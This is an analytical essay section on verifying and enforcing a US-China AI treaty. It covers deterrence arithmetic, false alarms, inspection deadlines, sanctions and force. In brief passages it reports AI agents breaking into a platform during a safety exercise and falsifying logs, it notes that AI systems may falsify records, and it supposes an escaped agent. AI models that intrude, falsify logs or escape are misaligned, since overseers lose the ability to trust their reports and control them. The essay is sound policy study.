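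Beijing would probably object if American officials ran the servers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over possible tracking and remote shutdown functions in its H20 chips. Nvidia denied that the chips had them. The Straits Times reports that the American restrictions of 16 November cover chips in overseas data centers where Chinese companies can rent computing power. If American officials monitored those data centers for a treaty, they would also learn which Chinese customers to cut off.

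A body that both governments controlled would be easier for China to accept. It could borrow a rule from the nuclear trade, in which suppliers generally require buyers to accept IAEA inspection. Chipmakers would sell only to countries that admitted the joint inspectors, and China would have to impose the same condition on exports of its own chips. Host countries might resent rules that the two strongest AI powers wrote for everyone else. India has never joined the NPT, because it considers the treaty's privileges for five nuclear powers unfair. It would probably refuse an AI agreement that opened Indian data centers to inspectors while exempting American and Chinese military ones.

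## What should follow when a violation is suspected or found?

Inspectors with enough access will eventually report something that looks like cheating, and governments will then have to decide how to respond. Fred Iklé, a strategist who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem in "After Detection—What?", published in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. He argued that the risk of detection won't deter a state that expects to discourage, get around or absorb the other side's reaction.

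Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, listed four kinds of reaction: protests from world opinion, political steps by the injured country, military steps that restore the situation as it would have been without an agreement, and steps that go further. He had little faith in world opinion, because people forget quickly. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, explains why restoration is also a weak deterrent. A cheat gains an advantage if nobody notices, and is no worse off than without a treaty if the other side does. Iklé summed up the cheat's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even". He thought punishment would deter better, but the injured country would have to pay for a military build-up and accept the risk of a sharper arms race.

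In the payoff model, restoration means a penalty, P, of zero. The model also assumes that the injured government always reacts. If it reacts to only a fraction, r, of the breaches it learns about in time, deterrence depends on d × r instead of on the chance of timely detection, d, alone. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of breaches in time and the government reacts to 60 per cent of those, d × r is 0.48. This is below the 0.67 needed to deter cheating without a penalty, and slightly below the 0.50 needed with a penalty of 20.

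### What an alarm proves

A government also has to avoid punishing an innocent state. Suppose that 5 per cent of rivals run a covert project, and that a warning sign, such as a tip or an odd satellite image, appears for 80 per cent of those rivals and 10 per cent of honest ones. Of 1,000 rivals, 50 cheat, and the sign appears for 40 of them. It also appears for 95 of the 950 honest rivals. Only 40 of the 135 warnings are correct, so a single warning means there is about a 30 per cent chance that the rival is cheating.

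A second, independent alarm with the same error rates would sound for 32 of the 40 cheats and for nine or ten of the 95 honest states. A state that set off both alarms would have a 77 per cent chance of being a cheat. If the second alarm did not sound, the chance would fall to 9 per cent.

Two alarms are often less independent than they look. If both come from analysts who rely on the same informant, the second might sound for 60 per cent of the honest states that set off the first. The chance that a state that set off both was cheating would then be only 36 per cent. Before the Iraq war, the claim that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories rested mostly on one informant, who had invented it. A third country that wanted an AI agreement to fail could forge evidence for several agencies to find.

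A cheating state can also prepare for the second check. If it can pass that check nine times out of ten, as often as an honest state does, a clean result leaves the chance that it is cheating at 30 per cent. Even an honest government may hand over false records, because its AI systems may have falsified them. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 AI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

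Honest states should expect to come under suspicion. With one check a year and a 10 per cent rate of false alarms, an honest state has a 65 per cent chance of setting off at least one alarm in ten years. In the earlier example of a preventive attack, a state struck once it judged the probability of danger to be above 0.20. Seven in ten such alarms are false, so a single alarm implies a 0.30 probability of a covert project. If the state treated every covert project as that kind of danger, one alarm would be enough to start a war.

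The response should therefore depend on the strength of the evidence. At a 30 per cent chance of cheating, a step is worth taking only if the good it does when a state is cheating is at least 2.3 times the harm it does when the state is honest. At 77 per cent, the good needs to be only 0.3 times the harm. Asking a question easily meets the 2.3 threshold because it does very little harm to an honest state, while sanctions would probably fall short of it.

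### From a question to a finding

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues gives deadlines for some of the steps between an alarm and a response. The table adds illustrative deadlines for the rest and suggests what evidence each step should require.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | Any party, alone | Acknowledgement in 36 hours and an answer in 5 days (draft treaty) | One credible alarm |
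| Data exchange | The treaty's technical body | 3 days (illustrative) | An answer that leaves the alarm unexplained |
| Challenge inspection | A council of member governments | Access within 24 hours of its decision (draft treaty) | A second, independent alarm, or a refusal to supply data |
| Joint technical finding | Inspectors from both sides and from other countries | 7 days (illustrative) | Chips, records and interviews at the site |
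| Agreed consequences | The council, from a list settled in advance | 2 days (illustrative) | The finding, with any dissent |

The five days for an answer are half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows, and Scher and colleagues think even five days may be too long.

Private talks can resolve many suspected violations. From 1972, American and Soviet officials met privately at least twice a year in the Standing Consultative Commission to discuss compliance with their first agreements on missiles and missile defence. The Americans asked about new Soviet silos that might hold extra missiles. The Soviets said the silos were launch-control posts, and American intelligence later concluded that this was true. The Soviets objected that shelters over American silos hid the silos from satellites, and the Americans made the shelters smaller. But the commission had no inspectors and no arbiter,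 so it could not settle the dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar.

The IAEA can go further, because it has its own inspectors and a board of member states that can formally find a country in breach. In 1992 its analysts found that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, and American satellite pictures showed two sites that might hold the missing waste. The agency demanded a special inspection in February 1993 and gave North Korea a month to agree. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the NPT. The refusal was good reason to take the case to the next stage, though it did not prove what was at the sites.

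An AI treaty would need a rule that stops a suspected state from blocking its own inspection. The draft requires consensus in an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council votes against it within 12 hours. With only two members on the council, blocking an inspection under that rule would take both votes, so the suspected state could not do it alone. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in any one country would still protect an honest state from harassment.

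Under the draft, officials could watch the site during the 24 hours before access and search anyone who left. A day is long enough to wipe a set of drives, but not to remove 10,000 chips unseen. The inspectors would be chosen from lists prepared in advance, and both the accuser and the accused would have to approve them.

A joint finding matters because many governments will not take an accuser's word. Roberts writes that the Reagan administration failed to persuade its allies that the Soviet Union and its partners were using chemical and biological weapons in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia, the "Yellow Rain" affair. The Clinton administration had similar trouble after it bombed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan. Roberts adds that arguing about American evidence can be more convenient for allies than acting on it. An inspection partly solves this problem, because inspectors can visit a building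 because of a secret tip and then base the finding on what they see, without exposing the source. If the inspectors disagree, the council should receive both opinions, since requiring unanimity would let the suspect's own experts veto a finding.

War on the Rocks recommends that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it, so that they don't argue about this in the middle of a crisis. In the Reagan years Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican who had advised on arms talks, complained that the debate over Soviet violations was full of "quibbling over technical and legalistic trivia", when the real issue was the state of American military power. An AI agreement could set a small penalty for an undeclared office with 20 chips and a severe one for a hidden data center with 10,000.

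### Staying ahead of a breakout

Detection, procedure and response together must take less time than the cheat needs for a useful breakout. The steps in the table add up to 18 days if the council decides at once. That is shorter than the 29 days in which 100,000 hidden H100s could reach 10^26 FLOP, but too long to stop most runs just above the draft's cap. The IAEA's usual pace would be far too slow. An opposition group exposed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, but the agency's board did not find Iran in breach until September 2005, and the UN Security Council did not impose sanctions until December 2006.

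Gan's model shows how much a quick procedure helps. Two years into the pause, a cheating follower needs 5.7 months to catch up. If the leader needs two months to restart and the procedure takes three, inspectors have only three weeks to raise the first alarm. Cutting the procedure to 18 days would give them about three months.

The leader could also restart faster by keeping spare capacity, meaning idle chips and a team of engineers who could resume work within days. But its rival would want the same, and spare capacity is what a state needs for a breakout. The two could keep equal reserves switched off under joint seals and agree that either may open its reserve after 48 hours' notice, so that breaking a seal without notice would be a clear warning.

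Pausing some of the treaty's duties would also give states more time. The Vienna Convention lets an injured state suspend a treaty after a material breach, but an AI agreement could allow a shorter, partial suspension on suspicion alone. For example, while a query was unresolved, the accuser might be allowed to prepare, but not start, a training run that the treaty would normally forbid. The suspension should lapse after about a month unless inspectors confirm the breach, because otherwise a false alarm could quietly end the agreement.

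The suspect could help by switching off the disputed site until inspectors arrive. At an illustrative rental price of $2 per chip per hour, leaving 10,000 chips idle for ten days would cost $4.8 million, far less than the cost of a race.

All this is necessary because the draft lets states keep their chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the objection that a state could therefore break out too quickly for others to stop it. If the world scrapped its AI chips and the factories that make them, a state that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild them. But Scher and colleagues prefer to keep today's AI services running, and rely on strong verification and a willingness to enforce the rules.

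### Choosing a response

| Response | How soon it could work | Effect on a hidden project | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspended chip supply | Months to years | It cannot grow, but keeps the chips it has | Retaliation in other trade |
| Sanctions | Months to years | None directly | Governments give up first |
| Matched development | Weeks to months | None, but its lead shrinks | A new race |
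| Force | Hours to days | Destroys what the attacker can find | War |

Suspending the supply of chips is the response most closely related to the offence, but Washington already withholds its best chips from China, so it has little left to suspend. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the November restrictions, and that Trump suggested selling China Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the most advanced. An agreement that allowed such sales while China complied would give Washington something to withdraw, but it would also give China more computing power to misuse.

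Penalties could also be built into chips. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's clusters, and offline licences that several parties would have to renew. Either would work quickly, but only on declared chips, so a hidden project would continue while its owner's commercial data centers shut down.

Sanctions have a mixed record. According to Roberts, the American negotiator Robert Gallucci considered them instrumental in getting North Korea to make the decisions Washington wanted in the 1990s. North Korea later left the NPT anyway, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its weapons despite sanctions ever since. Iklé expected sanctions to work better on cautious violators than on adventurous ones. He also expected the injured country to have other interests that it would not want to risk. In Shenzhen, during a dispute over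 chips, Trump said he would ask Xi to "do more for our farmers" (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). A president seeking that help might not keep up trade sanctions for long.

Other countries may not help much either. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in making North Korea comply, and East Asian states showed little interest in making Iraq comply, because a violator in another region did not threaten them. The Security Council, which enforces several older treaties, could not act against the United States or China, because each has a veto.

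In matched development, the injured state restarts its own work until it has caught up. This is the most credible response between the two leading powers because it needs nobody's permission. It is restoration in Iklé's sense, so it deters only if detection is likely. It can also turn a discovered breach into a race. The injured state could reduce that danger by announcing a ceiling, such as the capability it believes the hidden project has reached, and offering to stop there if the violator surrenders its chips. With trust at its lowest, the offer would be hard to believe without inspectors on both sides.

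### Force in the draft treaty

The draft by Scher and colleagues allows members to take "Protective Actions". A member with credible evidence that someone is breaking the rules in order to build superintelligence could sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb a data center. Except in an emergency, it would first have to try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to publish its purpose, targets and conditions for stopping, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. The other members would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action.

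The draft therefore requires consensus to inspect a building but lets one state decide to destroy it. A council reviews the attack afterwards, and the attacking state may be a member.

The obvious objection is that such an attack could cause the war the agreement was meant to prevent. A government that has lost a data center, and perhaps some of its people, may not accept that the attack was measured, whatever it promised when it signed. If the alarm was false, that government will know it was innocent. The draft also appeals to the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter, but that article refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not an armed attack.

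Scher and colleagues reply that states will act against a grave danger whether or not a treaty mentions it. In their view, writing the threat of force into the treaty makes it a clearer deterrent and lets the drafters limit it. They stress that force must be a last resort, but want it available because some leader may wrongly believe that a recklessly built superintelligence would be worth having. They also hope that the short deadlines will persuade states to wait for a ruling before they act.

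Their case for explicit limits is sound, since an unwritten threat has none. Their precedents are less reassuring, because neither Iran nor Iraq could answer with nuclear weapons. They cite the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025, and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. The threat might work against a small state outside the agreement, but it has the same weaknesses as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction between the United States and China. The clause would be safer if it first required either a joint finding or a refused inspection.

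The rules on withdrawal depend on the same threat of attack. A member would have to give 12 months' notice, compared with 90 days under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it left. A state leaving in order to race ahead in AI would be unlikely to comply unless it feared an attack.

### A supervised comparison project

Governments will want to know how far a hidden project could have got, but after several years without frontier research, nobody would have recent experience to judge from. One proposal is for the treaty body to run its own closely supervised project, with only as many chips as it thinks a cheat could hide, to see what it can build. A MIRI researcher has said the idea sometimes looks to him like chasing a ghost off a cliff and sometimes like the ordinary practice of hiring hackers to test one's own defences.

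If the project showed that 10,000 chips could produce nothing dangerous in two years, a small discrepancy in the chip register would no longer justify a crisis. If the project made rapid progress, the parties would know they had to shorten their deadlines.

But the treaty body would have to guess how many chips to use, and the same researcher estimates that between 10,000 and 500,000 might escape monitoring. A project at the low end could have a fiftieth as many chips as the covert project, while one at the high end might be larger than any real covert project and build the system that the treaty forbids. A hidden team might also have one good idea that the supervised team lacks, so slow progress by the supervised team would be only weak evidence that a hidden team was also progressing slowly. Fast progress would itself be dangerous, because staff would go home knowing the methods, and a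 thief could copy the model.

In a safer version, rivals would train only small models, extrapolate from them and stop at a capability level agreed beforehand. Extrapolation is unreliable for abilities that appear only at large scale. Even so, this version is probably the most that rivals should attempt while nobody knows how to keep a superintelligence under control.

### What the US-China channel can do

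The channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to in September is the only part of these arrangements that either government has accepted. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November that it would let each side promptly warn the other of serious incidents (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). Its main use would be to keep either side from mistaking an accident for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it was unclear how one government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

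The US-China channel for AI incidents could also carry the first query about a suspected breach, because a private question lets the other side correct a mistake without losing face. Each government would have to name the officials at its end and give them technical staff. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the September announcement, the White House gave no starting date and did not specify what information the two sides would share.

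A channel can't guarantee an answer, or a truthful one. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the American defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart the same day, and Beijing declined. A government could call a deliberate attack an accident, and the other side would have no inspectors to send. Governments may be least willing to report the worst incidents. If an agent built on a secret model escaped and did something that no known system could do, warning the other side would reveal the project. Paul Triolo told VOA that the channel's durability would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.
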